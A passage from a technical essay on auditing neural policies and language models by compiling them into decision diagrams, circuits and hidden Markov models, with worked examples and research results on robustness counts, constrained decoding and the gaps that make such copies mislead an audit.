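3. If exactly one of the first two is on, test detector 3 and brake if it is on. One node is enough here, because it no longer matters which of the first two was on.

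The diagram has four test nodes, while a tree would need five. To count the inputs that lead to braking, the auditor works from the bottom up. At the last node, one of the two cases leads to braking. There are two nodes for detector 2. Three of four cases lead to braking at the one reached when detector 1 is on, and one of four at the one reached when it is off. In total, four of the eight inputs lead to braking.

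The same method computes probabilities. Suppose an obstacle is ahead and each detector registers it with independent probability 0.9. The last node then leads to braking with probability 0.9. The two nodes for detector 2 give 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. At the top, the probability of braking is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.972, so the vehicle fails to brake 2.8% of the time.

An auditor can also count violations of a rule by writing the rule as a second diagram and combining it with the network's. If the vehicle must brake whenever detector 1 is on, the only violation is the input where detector 1 is on and the others are off. This is one of the eight possible inputs, and its probability is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009.

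An ordered binary decision diagram tests the inputs in the same order on every path. A neuron's diagram stays small when all its weights have the same size. If the neuron fires when at least k of its n inputs are on, the diagram needs at most k(n − k + 1) test nodes. For 50 of 100 inputs, that is 2,550 nodes, which cover about 10³⁰ possible input combinations.

Unequal weights make the diagram larger, because two paths can share a node only if their running totals give the same output for every setting of the remaining inputs. With integer weights, many paths have equal totals, and the diagram's size grows at most in proportion to n times the sum of the absolute values of the weights and threshold. With arbitrary decimal weights, every combination of inputs could have a different total, and the best general limit that Shi and colleagues give is on the order of 2ⁿᐟ² nodes.

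They therefore tried rounding single neurons with 256 inputs, trained to tell a handwritten 0 from a 1. Accuracy averaged about 97.8% with one digit of precision and 98.6% with two. With five digits, all ten attempts to build a diagram ran out of memory. Each diagram is exact for the rounded neuron, which may differ from the trained one.

### From neurons to a network

To compile a whole network, the program first connects the neurons' diagrams the way the neurons are connected. This gives a circuit that computes the right output but can't yet answer counting queries, because the same input usually feeds several neurons, so the circuit is not decomposable. The program then works upward from the inputs, combining diagrams with "and", "or" and "not" so that each intermediate result stays tractable. Combining two diagrams can take time proportional to the product of their sizes.

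Shi and colleagues build sentential decision diagrams, which branch on whole formulas instead of single variables (Darwiche, 2023, *Logic for Explainable AI*). Ordered diagrams are a special case, and sentential diagrams can be exponentially smaller than ordered ones. Sentential diagrams are decomposable and deterministic, so counting takes time proportional to their size.

Bertossi and León (2023), in *Efficient Computation of Shap Explanation Scores for Neural Network Classifiers*, give an example small enough to follow by hand. Three inputs feed three hidden neurons:

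- The first fires when at least two of these hold: x₁ is off, x₂ is off, x₃ is on.
- The second fires when at least two inputs are off.
- The third fires when at least two inputs are on.

The output neuron fires when at least two of three conditions hold: the first neuron fires, the second neuron fires, and the third neuron does not fire. With three inputs, the third neuron fires exactly when the second does not, so the last two conditions always hold or fail together and the first neuron never affects the output. The whole network fires when at least two inputs are off, and its diagram again has four test nodes.

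Their real network has 13 hidden neurons and predicts from 13 yes/no features whether houses in a Californian neighbourhood are expensive. Writing it as a logical formula took 1.3 hours, and turning the formula into a circuit with 18,671 nodes took less than a second. Thirteen yes/no features have only 8,192 combinations, so a plain table of the network's outputs would have been smaller than the circuit and would have answered any counting query.

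The circuit did help Bertossi and León with a harder calculation, computing Shap scores, which measure how much each feature contributed to a decision by averaging over all subsets of the other features. Computing them for 100 cases took 7.7 hours by querying the network and 4.2 minutes with an algorithm that uses the circuit's structure.

### What the counts showed about robustness

Shi and colleagues compiled networks with far too many possible inputs to list in a table. The inputs were black-and-white images of 16 × 16 pixels, of which there are 2²⁵⁶. Each network had two convolutional layers, in which each neuron takes its input from a small patch (nine pixels in the first layer), followed by a single output neuron.

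One network distinguished images of 0 from images of 1 with 98.74% test accuracy. Its decision diagram had 5,900 nodes, and a query on it showed that three white pixels in one image of a 0 were enough to make the network answer "0", whatever the values of the other 253 pixels. Shi and colleagues then drew an image that looks like a 1 but has those three pixels white, and the network classified it as a 0. The test accuracy had not revealed this weakness. The diagram also gave the exact probability that each pixel is white when the network answers "1", assuming all images are equally likely. An auditor could use the same kind of query to find which conditions are typical when a policy takes an unsafe action.

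They also measured robustness, which they define as the smallest number of inputs that must change to flip the decision. In the braking example, if all three detectors are on, two must change before the vehicle stops braking. If exactly two are on, one change is enough. The average over all eight input combinations is 1.25. For a large network, the program starts with the set of accepted combinations, keeps those that stay accepted no matter which single input changes, counts them, and repeats the process on the smaller set. It does the same for the rejected combinations.

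Shi and colleagues applied this to two networks that distinguish the digit 1 from the digit 2. The networks had the same architecture and training data and differed only in their random seeds.

| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on test images | 98.18% | 96.93% |
| Nodes in the diagram | 1,298 | 203 |
| Average robustness over all possible images | 11.77 pixels | 3.62 pixels |
| Highest robustness of any image | 27 pixels | 13 pixels |
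| Average robustness on test images | 4.47 pixels | 2.61 pixels |

The counts showed a large difference between two networks with similar accuracy. But the first network's exact average over all 2²⁵⁶ possible images was more than twice its average on real digits, because almost all of those images are random noise. The choice of input distribution changed the answer far more than any sampling error would have. Tang, Hatano and Takimoto (2023) consider an average over all possible inputs of little practical use, so in *Boosting-Based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions* they average over a sample of images instead.

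*BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) counts images close to a real one. The weights in its networks are also binary, +1 or −1, so every hidden neuron tests whether at least k conditions hold. The program builds a diagram for each layer and joins it to the diagram for the preceding layers. It considers only the values that the chosen inputs can produce, which keeps the diagrams smaller.

Their most accurate network correctly identifies the digit in a 784-pixel image 88% of the time. They tested it on ten images, one of each digit. For eight of them, changing up to six pixels never altered the answer. This covers about 320 trillion images around each of the eight, too many to test one by one. Changing a single pixel could make the network misread the 1, and it misread the 5 without any changes.

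The diagrams also show which errors occur. With up to two pixels changed, every misreading of the 1 was a 2, and every misreading of the 5 was a 3. For a policy, the same query would distinguish dangerous wrong actions from harmless ones.

A smaller network misclassified 44.8% of the images that differed from the originals by at most two pixels. Much of that figure reflects the network's poor accuracy rather than its sensitivity to small changes, because it also misclassified six of the ten originals.

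### Why the diagrams become too large

The size of a decision diagram depends partly on the order in which it tests the inputs. Suppose a network has 20 hidden neurons, each of which fires when both of its own two inputs are on, and an output neuron that fires if any of the 20 does. A diagram of this network needs 40 test nodes if it tests the two inputs of each neuron one after the other. If it tests the first input of every neuron before any second input, it needs about two million nodes for the same function, because it must keep a separate path for every combination of the first 20 results.

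A set of n inputs has n! possible orders, and finding the best one is NP-hard, so programs rely on rules of thumb or try many orders. Tang and colleagues avoid this search by building each neuron's diagram from the top down, choosing at each level the input that best separates firing from not firing. Their program then merges nodes where similar proportions of input combinations make the neuron fire, and continues until the diagram is correct for every combination of inputs. The diagram is small if the neuron's weighted sum is always well away from the threshold.

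On ten networks like those of Shi and colleagues, the resulting circuits had 15% to 61% fewer gates than circuits built with the earlier exact method. Checking robustness took 15% to 31% less time, but still took between 53 minutes and two hours per network. The program also has to list all 2ⁿ input combinations for a neuron with n inputs, which is easy for a patch of nine pixels and impossible for a neuron with 256 inputs.

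A better input order doesn't solve the problem of shared inputs. In the example with 20 hidden neurons, each has its own inputs, so one order suits all of them. In a fully connected layer, every neuron uses every input, and two paths can safely merge only if they leave the same decision to make for all the neurons together. If ten hidden neurons share 64 inputs, there are about four billion possible paths after 32 tests. Each neuron's running total can have 33 values, so there are more combinations of ten totals than there are paths, and few paths may be able to merge.

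Zhang and colleagues could not compile a network of exactly this size within eight hours. They found that the number of neurons in each layer probably has the most effect on how hard a network is to compile, while adding layers had mixed effects. Some functions have no small diagram under any variable order. The table shows their program's results on digit recognition, where random guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

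| Inputs | Hidden neurons | Accuracy | Images covered by the diagram | Time | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 32 | 29% | All | 0.8 seconds | 18,864 |
| 36 | 25 | 27% | All | 3 hours | 153 million |
| 64 | 10 | 49% | All | Unfinished after 8 hours | – |
| 784 | 180 | 88% | Up to 6 pixels from a given image | 4 minutes on average | 2.9 million |
| 784 | 200 | 87% | Up to 6 pixels from a given image | 3 hours on average; 1 of 10 unfinished | 16 million |

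Zhang and colleagues could compile some networks for all inputs, but those networks were barely useful as classifiers. They could compile the accurate ones only for the neighbourhood of one image at a time. An auditor can use such a local diagram to see how a policy reacts to small disturbances in a known situation, but not to compute the overall probability of an unsafe action. Shi and colleagues compiled a 256-pixel network for all inputs, but it had narrow patches and only two classes.

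### How far exact counting has come

Progress since 2021 has mostly come from faster programs. *Precise Quantitative Analysis of Binarized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) spreads the work over several processor cores, which makes large cases much faster. But the largest networks it reports have 784 inputs and 200 hidden neurons, the same as in 2021. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) still describes existing solvers and counters as limited to toy networks with hundreds of neurons and a few layers.

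Yang and colleagues count directly on the binary network instead of building a diagram, so each new question needs a new calculation. Their test set has 960 problems, each of which requires counting the inputs near a given one that change the network's answer. Ganak, an exact counter, solved 424 of them, and a second exact counter solved none. Their own approximate counter solved 868.

The approximate counter adds random conditions that each rule out about half of the remaining solutions. Once only a few are left, it counts them and doubles the result once for every condition it added. With the settings used, the answer is within a factor of 1.8 of the truth with probability at least 80%, however rare the event is. That is accurate enough for an auditor who wants to know whether a risk is nearer one in a thousand or one in a million. Ordinary sampling offers no such guarantee for rare events.

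Zhang and colleagues checked an earlier approximate counter, from *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (2019), against their exact counts. It was within the guaranteed factor in 89 of 115 cases (77%), and the shortfall from the guaranteed 80% could be chance. Their diagrams were also 5 to 1,340 times faster on the networks they compared. So approximate counting isn't always faster than exact counting, especially for small neighbourhoods.

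An exact method also depends on correct software. Yang and colleagues had their counter write a certificate for each answer and used a separate program to check the certificates. While developing this, they found a bug in their solver that would have been hard to catch with ordinary testing. They obtained certified counts for 827 of the 960 problems within the time limit.

Recent research also compiles other kinds of model. *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (2026) compiles random forests, collections of decision trees that vote, and computes how many features must change to flip a decision and all the shortest ways to flip it. *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2026) does similar work for classifiers based on probabilities. An auditor could copy a neural policy into a forest and then compile the forest exactly. The forest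 would probably match the policy better than a single tree would, but it would still be an imperfect copy.

### When the binary network is itself a copy

Some engineers use binary networks because they need little memory and run fast on small devices. If the deployed policy is binary, the diagram describes the policy itself, and the only remaining errors are in the assumed inputs, the definition of "unsafe" and the software. Most neural policies, though, have full-precision weights and smooth activations. An auditor would first have to convert such a policy into a binary network, and the diagram would be exact only for that network.

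Tang and colleagues measured part of this binarisation gap. They trained a digit classifier with smooth activations, which let a neuron output any value between 0 and 1, then replaced these activations with yes/no steps. Accuracy fell from 99.73% to 99.22%. Shi and colleagues made the same replacement in their networks before compiling them.

The smooth network was wrong on 0.27% of the test images and the binary one on 0.78%. Since there are only two classes, the networks must have disagreed on between 0.51% and 1.05% of the images. A policy that disagreed with its diagram that often could be far more likely to act unsafely than the diagram indicates, as in the earlier example with a total variation distance of 0.01.

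The gap can also affect the properties an auditor wants to prove. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier findings that a network with reduced precision doesn't necessarily keep the original's properties. As with the toy Pong tree, a proof or violation found in the binary network may not hold for the original.

Using a few more bits per value would presumably narrow the gap, but *QVIP* (2022) notes that the decision-diagram methods can hardly be extended to such networks because the number of possible values becomes too large. Unless the binary network replaces the original, as VIPER's trees do, the auditor must again measure how often the two disagree.

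## A hidden Markov model copied from a language model

A language model takes a text of any length and assigns a probability to every possible next token, whereas a tree or decision diagram takes a fixed list of features and returns one action. A copy of a language model therefore has to be a probability distribution over whole texts, and researchers have mostly used a hidden Markov model (HMM) for this.

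*Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024) presents Ctrl-G, which makes a language model follow conditions such as "include these phrases" or "use between 10 and 20 words". It builds on GeLaTo, a method from *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation* (Zhang, Dang and colleagues, 2023) that handled only keywords. Both were designed to steer text rather than to audit models, but at every token they compute the probability, under the HMM, that the rest of the text will meet a condition. An auditor wants the same probability for the language model.

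### Fitting the HMM

The program first has the language model write a large number of texts, with no condition imposed. It then fits the HMM by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the probabilities that make those texts as likely as possible. This also minimises the KL divergence from the language model to the HMM:

KL = average, over the language model's texts x, of [log p_LM(x) − log p_HMM(x)]

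The first term doesn't depend on the HMM, so fitting the HMM can lower the divergence only by raising the second term. The average is over the language model's output, so texts that it rarely generates have almost no effect on the fit.

For GeLaTo, Zhang and colleagues copied GPT-2 large, which they had adapted to everyday sentences, into an HMM with 4,096 hidden states. They trained the HMM for 40 rounds, each on 200,000 new texts of 32 tokens. This kind of HMM describes texts of one fixed length, so they padded shorter texts with end-of-text tokens and built the HMM so that only another end-of-text token can follow an end-of-text token.

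Ctrl-G's largest HMM was made from 5 million samples as a copy of TULU2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The HMM has 32,768 hidden states and about 2 billion parameters, roughly half of which are the probabilities of moving from one hidden state to another. Its structure, rather than its size, lets it answer exact queries.

### Writing the condition as an automaton

Ctrl-G needs the condition in the form of a deterministic finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads a text one token at a time and always has exactly one next state. It accepts the text if it finishes in an accepting state. The Ctrl-G paper's example checks whether a text contains the phrase "gets cold", and it needs three states:

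- In state A, nothing relevant has come up. The token "gets" leads to B, and any other token leads back to A.
- In state B, the latest token was "gets". The token "cold" leads to C, another "gets" leads back to B, and anything else leads to A.
- In state C, the phrase has appeared. Every token leads back to C, which is the accepting state.

An auditor could build such an automaton for each unsafe phrase on a list. Standard algorithms combine automata with "and", "or" and "not", so a single automaton can accept any text that contains a phrase from one list and none from another. Combining many automata can produce a very large one.

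The automaton reads tokens rather than words. GPT-2 splits "snowing" into two tokens and "frisbee" into three. A language model can often produce the same word through more than one sequence of tokens, so an audit whose automaton accepts only the usual sequence would miss the others and report too low a probability.

### The backward calculation

Suppose the program knows the HMM's hidden state z and the automaton's state s after t tokens. The earlier text then gives no further information about whether the automaton will accept. The HMM's future depends only on z, and the automaton's future depends only on s and the tokens still to come. So the program needs one number for each pair of states at each position. Let u(t, z, s) be the probability that the automaton accepts the finished text, which has n tokens. At the end of the text, u(n, z, s) is 1 if s is an accepting state and 0 otherwise.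 For earlier positions, the program works backward:

u(t, z, s) = Σ_z′ p(z′ | z) · Σ_s′ e(z′, s → s′) · u(t+1, z′, s′)

Here p(z′ | z) is the probability that the HMM moves from hidden state z to z′, and e(z′, s → s′) is the total probability that z′ emits a token that takes the automaton from s to s′. Grouping tokens by their effect on the automaton shortens the calculation because it combines the probabilities of thousands of tokens into a single number.

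A standard procedure called the forward algorithm reads the text so far and gives the probability of each current hidden state. The answer is then a weighted average:

p(condition | text so far) = Σ_z p(z | text so far) · u(t, z, s)

Suppose an HMM has two hidden states. It stays in state 1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves to state 2. It stays in state 2 with probability 0.8 and otherwise moves to state 1. After each transition, the current state emits a token, which is unsafe with probability 0.01 in state 1 and 0.2 in state 2. The auditor wants the probability of at least one unsafe token within two steps.

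The automaton has two states, "none so far" and "seen". Once it reaches "seen", the answer is 1. Let a and b be the probabilities from hidden states 1 and 2 while the automaton is still in "none so far". With one step left:

a₁ = 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.029

b₁ = 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.162

With two steps left, the first token may be unsafe, or it may be safe and the second unsafe:

a₂ = 0.9 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.029) + 0.1 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.162) ≈ 0.068

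b₂ = 0.2 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.029) + 0.8 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.162) ≈ 0.271

If, given the text so far, the HMM is in state 1 with probability 0.7, the answer is 0.7 × 0.068 + 0.3 × 0.271 ≈ 0.129. The text so far affects this answer only through the probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 and the state of the automaton, which is why an HMM makes weak use of context.

Generating a text of n tokens this way takes O(nmh²) time, where m is the number of edges (transitions between states) in the automaton and h is the number of hidden states in the HMM. For Ctrl-G's largest HMM, h² is about a billion. With an automaton of 900 edges, a size that Zhang and colleagues used in their timing tests, a text of 32 tokens takes roughly 3 × 10¹³ steps. A graphics processor can do that, and doubling the length of the text only doubles the number of steps.

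The table of u values doesn't depend on the prompt, so an auditor could compute it once for a given condition and length, then reuse it for thousands of contexts, running only the forward algorithm on each.

### How Ctrl-G uses the answer

To choose the next token, Ctrl-G multiplies two numbers for every candidate and rescales the products so that they add up to 1:

p(next token) ∝ p_LM(next token | text so far) × p_HMM(condition | text so far + next token)

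The language model gives the probability of the token given the text so far, and the HMM estimates the probability that the text will go on to meet the condition. If the language model supplied both probabilities, the formula would give exactly its own distribution over texts that meet the condition.

On CommonGen, a benchmark that gives three to five words and requires a sentence containing all of them, both GeLaTo and Ctrl-G met the condition every time. In a story-editing test with keyphrases and length limits, Ctrl-G with TULU2-7B again met every condition. GPT-4, a far larger model given only written instructions, met 57% of them when continuing a story and 36% when filling a gap in one. Newer language models still fail at harder conditions. *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (Sun and Meel, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna on 500 conditions such as "one of these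 words appears exactly once", and the model met 61% of them.

### One weight per token in place of an automaton

Most of what auditors worry about is not a list of phrases. Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *TRACE Back from the Future*, therefore replace the automaton with a classifier that is simple enough to fit into the same backward calculation. Their method, TRACE, gives every token in the vocabulary a weight w between 0 and 1. It multiplies the weights of all the tokens in a text and treats the product as the probability that the text is non-toxic. The recurrence then needs only the hidden state:

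v(t, z) = Σ_z′ p(z′ | z) · [Σ_x p(x | z′) · w(x)] · v(t+1, z′)

with v(n, z) = 1 at the end of the text. The term in square brackets is the average weight of the tokens x that z′ emits. In the two-state example, giving the unsafe token a weight of 0 and every other token a weight of 1 returns 1 − 0.129 = 0.871, the probability of no unsafe token within two steps. Weights between 0 and 1 allow for tokens that are only sometimes a bad sign.

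Weng and colleagues fitted the weights to scores from Perspective, an online service that rates the toxicity of text. Fitting weights for a new property takes about ten seconds or less once the HMM is trained, and steering adds about 10% to the language model's running time. They trained an HMM with 4,096 hidden states on 10 million samples from GPT-2 large. Drawing the samples took 18 hours on one graphics processor, and training took another two.

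They tested TRACE on prompts that tend to draw toxic continuations from language models, using 10,000 prompts for GPT-2 and 1,000 for Gemma-2B, an open model from Google. They generated 25 continuations for each prompt and scored them with Perspective. The table gives the average score of each prompt's most toxic continuation, the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scored 0.5 or higher, and the perplexity, a measure of fluency for which lower is usually better.

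| Model | Average highest toxicity | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.385 | 25.4% | 25.6 |
| With TRACE | 0.187 | 2.6% | 27.5 |
| With TRACE, stronger setting | 0.163 | 1.6% | 29.8 |
| Gemma-2B | 0.359 | 23% | 15.8 |
| With TRACE, HMM from 1 million samples | 0.195 | 3% | 16.8 |
| With TRACE, HMM from 10 million samples | 0.189 | 2% | 17.7 |

The training and test scores both came from Perspective, so some of the improvement may be specific to that service. GPT-4o mini, used as a second judge, also rated Gemma's text as less toxic with steering. The average rating rose from 4.39 to 4.69 on a scale where 5 is non-toxic.

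The last two rows are weak evidence for the conclusion Weng and colleagues draw from them, that the quality of the HMM matters a great deal. Ten times as much data lowered the average by 0.006 and the share of prompts by about one percentage point, or ten prompts in the test, while the text became slightly less fluent. The HMM trained on 1 million samples had already removed most of the toxicity.

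The classifier is the weaker part of the method. In Weng and colleagues' tests, multiplying token weights matched Perspective's toxicity scores with a log loss of 0.386, compared with 0.007 for a neural classifier. For political content, the losses were 0.0064 and 0.0003. Toxicity does not factorise into one weight per token because it depends on context, and a token's weight is the same wherever it appears. An insult adds as much to the toxicity score in a complaint about bullying as in the bullying itself, and a threat made of ordinary words gets a low score.

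TRACE also deliberately distorts its probabilities. Before fitting the weights, Weng and colleagues push the scores toward the extremes, so that a text with a 20% chance of being non-toxic enters the training as if the chance were about 2 in 100,000. This makes the classifier penalise bad tokens heavily. The stronger setting in the table applies a similar distortion while the model is writing, which reduces toxicity further. The distortion improves steering, but an auditor who took TRACE's output as the chance of a non-toxic text would be misled even if the HMM were a perfect copy of the language model.

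### From automata to grammars

Some conditions are easy to state but take a very large deterministic automaton to check. To check whether the twentieth token from the end of a text is on a list, the automaton has to record which of the last twenty tokens were on the list, because any of them could end up twentieth from the end. This takes about a million states. A nondeterministic automaton, in which one token can lead to several states at once, needs only about twenty states.

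The backward calculation gives wrong probabilities with such an automaton, because the same text can reach an accepting state by several paths. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows that combining the automaton directly with an HMM multiplies each text's probability by its number of accepting paths. An audit done this way would count some unsafe texts several times. Circuits that lack determinism have much the same problem, because one outcome is spread over several branches.

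Sun and Meel approximate the answer. They count each text only once by assigning it to a single path, and estimate the total from random samples of accepted endings. The estimate is within a chosen percentage of the HMM's exact answer, with a chosen level of confidence, even when the probability is very small. The running time grows only polynomially with the size of the automaton and the HMM. They allowed an error of 10%, but the largest error was about 0.3% in the 232 cases where they could also compute the exact answer. Their program met all 500 conditions with two small open models, whereas Ctrl-G met fewer than half within the time limit of 256 seconds because its deterministic automata grew too large.

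Program code and data formats such as JSON require matching brackets, but no finite automaton can check this when nesting can be arbitrarily deep. If the length of the text is limited, an automaton can check it, but needs a separate state for every arrangement of open brackets, and their number grows exponentially with the depth. *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models* (Scribner, Vergari and Belle, 2026) avoids this with a pushdown automaton, which adds a stack to the finite set of states. Opening a bracket puts a symbol on the stack, closing one removes it, and the text is valid if the stack is empty at the end. Pushdown automata with deterministic rules cover the grammars of most programming languages.

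Their calculation relies on a stack emptying from the top. If two open brackets close in exactly four tokens, the inner one closes first and the outer one takes the remaining tokens. Suppose every token is an opening or a closing bracket with probability 0.5 each, independently. One open bracket closes in exactly one token with probability 0.5, and in exactly three with probability 0.125, since only the sequence "open, close, close" does it. Two open brackets therefore close in exactly four tokens with probability 0.5 × 0.125 + 0.125 × 0.5 = 0.125. The program stores the answers for single symbols and combines them, so it never has to list whole stacks.

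With an HMM, the program also has to track which hidden state the model is in when each symbol leaves the stack, so it stores a number for every pair of hidden states and every length. Scribner and colleagues prove that the time and memory are polynomial, but the memory needed can still be very large. For an HMM the size of Ctrl-G's largest and texts of 100 tokens, even a grammar with one state and one stack symbol would need about 10¹¹ stored numbers. Their program matched a full listing of all texts in every case they checked, but the HMMs had only two hidden states and the texts at most ten tokens. They also name an obstacle to using the program with real language models, which is that tokens often don't line up with the symbols of the grammar. For example, a single token may contain a space and half a keyword.

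If this can be made to work at scale, an auditor could define "unsafe" as code with a certain structure, such as a delete command inside a loop, instead of a string of words.

### Choosing actions by their return

The same idea works for policies that choose actions. In offline reinforcement learning, a program learns only from recorded episodes. A common approach trains a GPT-style model on the records and then has it produce actions that should lead to a high return (total reward). In *A Tractable Inference Perspective of Offline RL*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that two such models could distinguish good actions from bad ones but usually picked actions only around the 70th percentile of their own estimates. Their method, Trifle, adds a probabilistic circuit. Like Ctrl-G, it is a tool for steering rather than auditing. An action for a simulated robot has several parts, such as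 the force at each joint, and the GPT model chooses them one by one. For each candidate part, the circuit computes the probability of a high return given that candidate and the parts already chosen, and Trifle multiplies the GPT model's probability by the result. The circuit can also compute an exact expected return, under its own distribution, by summing over all possible intermediate states, whereas the GPT model would have to sample. Trifle had the best score on seven of nine standard benchmarks. Liu and colleagues also prove a limit that matters for writing queries. Conditioning on the *expected* return being above a threshold is NP-hard even in a very simple tractable model, although conditioning on the return itself is easy.

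### Why steering tolerates errors that an audit can't

Ctrl-G's output meets the condition even if the HMM is a poor copy of the language model. Suppose the condition is that no unsafe token appears in the next two steps. The automaton cannot accept any sequence with an unsafe token in those steps, so the HMM's probability of meeting the condition after such a token is zero, whatever the HMM has learned, and Ctrl-G never chooses that token.

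Suppose the language model behaves like the HMM in the worked example, except that its unsafe rate in state 2 is 0.4 instead of 0.2. Steering with the faulty HMM still excludes every unsafe token. But an audit with the same HMM gives a risk of 0.129 within two steps, when the true figure for the unsteered language model is 0.224, and the auditor couldn't detect the error from the calculation.

A bad HMM can block steering by giving zero probability to every ending that would meet the condition, which leaves the program no token to choose. To bound the error in their generated text, Sun and Meel assume that this doesn't happen. An HMM that gives every token nonzero probability in every state avoids the problem.

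Steering also depends only on how the candidate tokens compare with each other. Suppose the language model gives two candidate next tokens equal probability, and the HMM gives the condition a probability of 0.9 after the first and 0.6 after the second. Ctrl-G then picks the first token 60% of the time. If the HMM's probabilities were ten times too low, at 0.09 and 0.06, Ctrl-G would still pick the first token 60% of the time, because the common factor cancels. An audit that reported those probabilities directly would be wrong by a factor of ten.

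When the HMM gets the comparison wrong, the text is worse but still meets the condition. In the extreme case, a program ignores probabilities and only blocks tokens that make the condition impossible. The Ctrl-G paper gives an example in which the sentence had to end with "in the park". Such a program wrote an unrelated, broken sentence and added the phrase to the end, while Ctrl-G wrote about a man and a woman out walking. In Sun and Meel's test, a program of this kind met all 500 conditions, but its text earned an average quality grade of about 1.8 out of 4, compared with about 2.5 for theirs. One of its sentences repeated the word "end" dozens of times before supplying the required word.

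Text quality improves with the HMM's fit to the language model, but a rough copy can still work. For GeLaTo, Zhang and colleagues steered GPT-2 with HMMs saved at different stages of training, and the text improved steadily as the fit did. Sun and Meel used HMMs with only 128 hidden states. Another version of GeLaTo has a setting for the HMM's weight relative to the language model, and it beat earlier methods with the HMM's share anywhere from 10% to 80%. Both GeLaTo and Ctrl-G also generate many candidates and keep the one that the language model rates most likely, which hides more of the HMM's errors.

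Sun and Meel state that their guarantees cover the gap between their estimate and the HMM's exact answer, but not the gap between the HMM and the language model. An auditor could therefore have an estimate proved to be within 10% of the HMM's answer when that answer is wrong about the language model by a factor of a hundred.

Another problem is that Zhang and colleagues fitted the HMM for TULU2 to continuations that followed one fixed instruction, "Continue the given text:", while an auditor would ask about many different prompts. Steering can work even when the HMM was fitted to nothing like the current prompt, because the language model still conditions on that prompt.

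A developer who only wants to prevent certain phrases may not need an audit, because they can deploy the steered system, which is built never to produce those phrases.

### Bringing the language model back into the calculation

An audit can use the HMM without relying on its probabilities. Dang and colleagues use the HMM and the automaton only to propose tokens. Their program writes several texts in parallel, and after each token it reweights each text by how likely the language model was to write that token compared with the steered process. It then duplicates texts with high weights and drops those with low ones. As the number of parallel texts grows, the results approach the language model's distribution over texts that meet the condition. With a worse HMM, the program needs more texts, but the results converge to the same distribution.

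Such weights can also give an auditor a probability. *Learning Structured Reasoning via Tractable Trajectory Control* (2026) uses Ctrl-G to train models on mathematics problems. It steers them toward phrases associated with useful habits, such as "working backwards" or "let me go back", and rewards successful attempts with reinforcement learning. To correct for the steering, it divides the probability that the unsteered model would have written each text by the probability that the steered model did. Both are products of known next-token probabilities, so the ratio is exact. The paper uses this ratio only for training. But if every steered text meets the condition, and steering can produce every text that does, the average ratio equals the probability that the unsteered model would meet the condition. An auditor could therefore use an unsafe phrase as the condition and estimate its probability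 by importance sampling, with the HMM-steered model as the second model that produces the rare event.

The answer has sampling error again, and a poor HMM can make that error large. Suppose there are only two unsafe texts, which the language model writes with probabilities 0.001 and 0.009, so the true risk is 0.01. The steered model writes the first with probability 0.99 and the second with probability 0.01. The ratios are about 0.001 and 0.9, and their average over many samples is 0.01, the true risk. But with ten samples, there is about a 90% chance that all ten are the first text, and the auditor then reports about 0.001, a tenth of the true risk. More samples would eventually correct this figure, whereas more computation on the HMM alone would return the same HMM answer.

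## Why the copy loses context, and hybrids that restore some of it

An HMM copied from a language model can answer questions about later text exactly, but it makes poor use of earlier context. Yidou-Weng and colleagues show this with the prefix "they fired the coach after just one". A reader would expect "season" or "game" next, but those words become much less likely if "employee" replaces "coach". An HMM copied from GPT-2 large gave almost the same next-token probabilities in both cases.

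This is a serious problem for auditors, who usually ask about behavior in a particular context. A copy that can't distinguish two contexts gives the same answer for both, roughly the average of the two true answers weighted by how common each context is. Suppose half of all texts contain word A, after which the original continues unsafely one time in 100. The other half contain word B, after which it does so one time in 10,000. The copy answers about 0.5% for both, which is half the true figure for A and fifty times the true figure for B. If only one text in a thousand contains A, the copy's answer falls to about 0.011%, which understates the risk after A by a factor of about 90. The copy's average over all texts is still correct, so comparing overall rates would not reveal the error.

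There is a hard limit on how much context an HMM can use. Its predictions depend on the prefix only through the probabilities of the hidden states. Yidou-Weng and colleagues prove that

I(prefix; continuation) ≤ log₂ h

where h is the number of hidden states and I is mutual information, which measures how much one part of a text reveals about the other. With 4,096 states, the limit is 12 bits. Identifying one token in GPT-2's vocabulary can take 15.6 bits, so an HMM of this size can't reliably carry even one arbitrary token from the prefix into the continuation.

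This limit alone doesn't explain the coach example, because remembering which of two words appeared takes only one bit. In *The Expressivity Boundary of Probabilistic Circuits*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) compare circuits with transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They find that circuits struggle to turn a summary of the context into a prediction and to combine information from different parts of the context.

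### Why the predictions are too vague

Each hidden state of an HMM has one fixed distribution over tokens. The context changes only the weights in the mixture:

p(next token | context) = Σ_z p(z | context) · p(next token | z)

A mixture of states can't give a token more probability than the state that gives it the most. Since each state can give more than half of its probability to only one token, an HMM with 4,096 states can be more than 50% sure of at most 4,096 of the roughly 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, whatever the context. But natural text contains many tokens that are almost certain given what came before, such as the second half of a split word.

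A transformer gives every token a score, called a logit, then exponentiates the scores and rescales the results to add up to 1. Adding scores therefore multiplies probabilities, up to rescaling, so separate clues can reinforce each other. Suppose one clue leaves only "season" and "game" possible, with equal probability, and another does the same for "season" and "year". Averaging the two distributions gives "season" a probability of 0.5, while multiplying and rescaling them gives it 1. An HMM could match this with a separate state for each combination of clues, but it would need a great many states.

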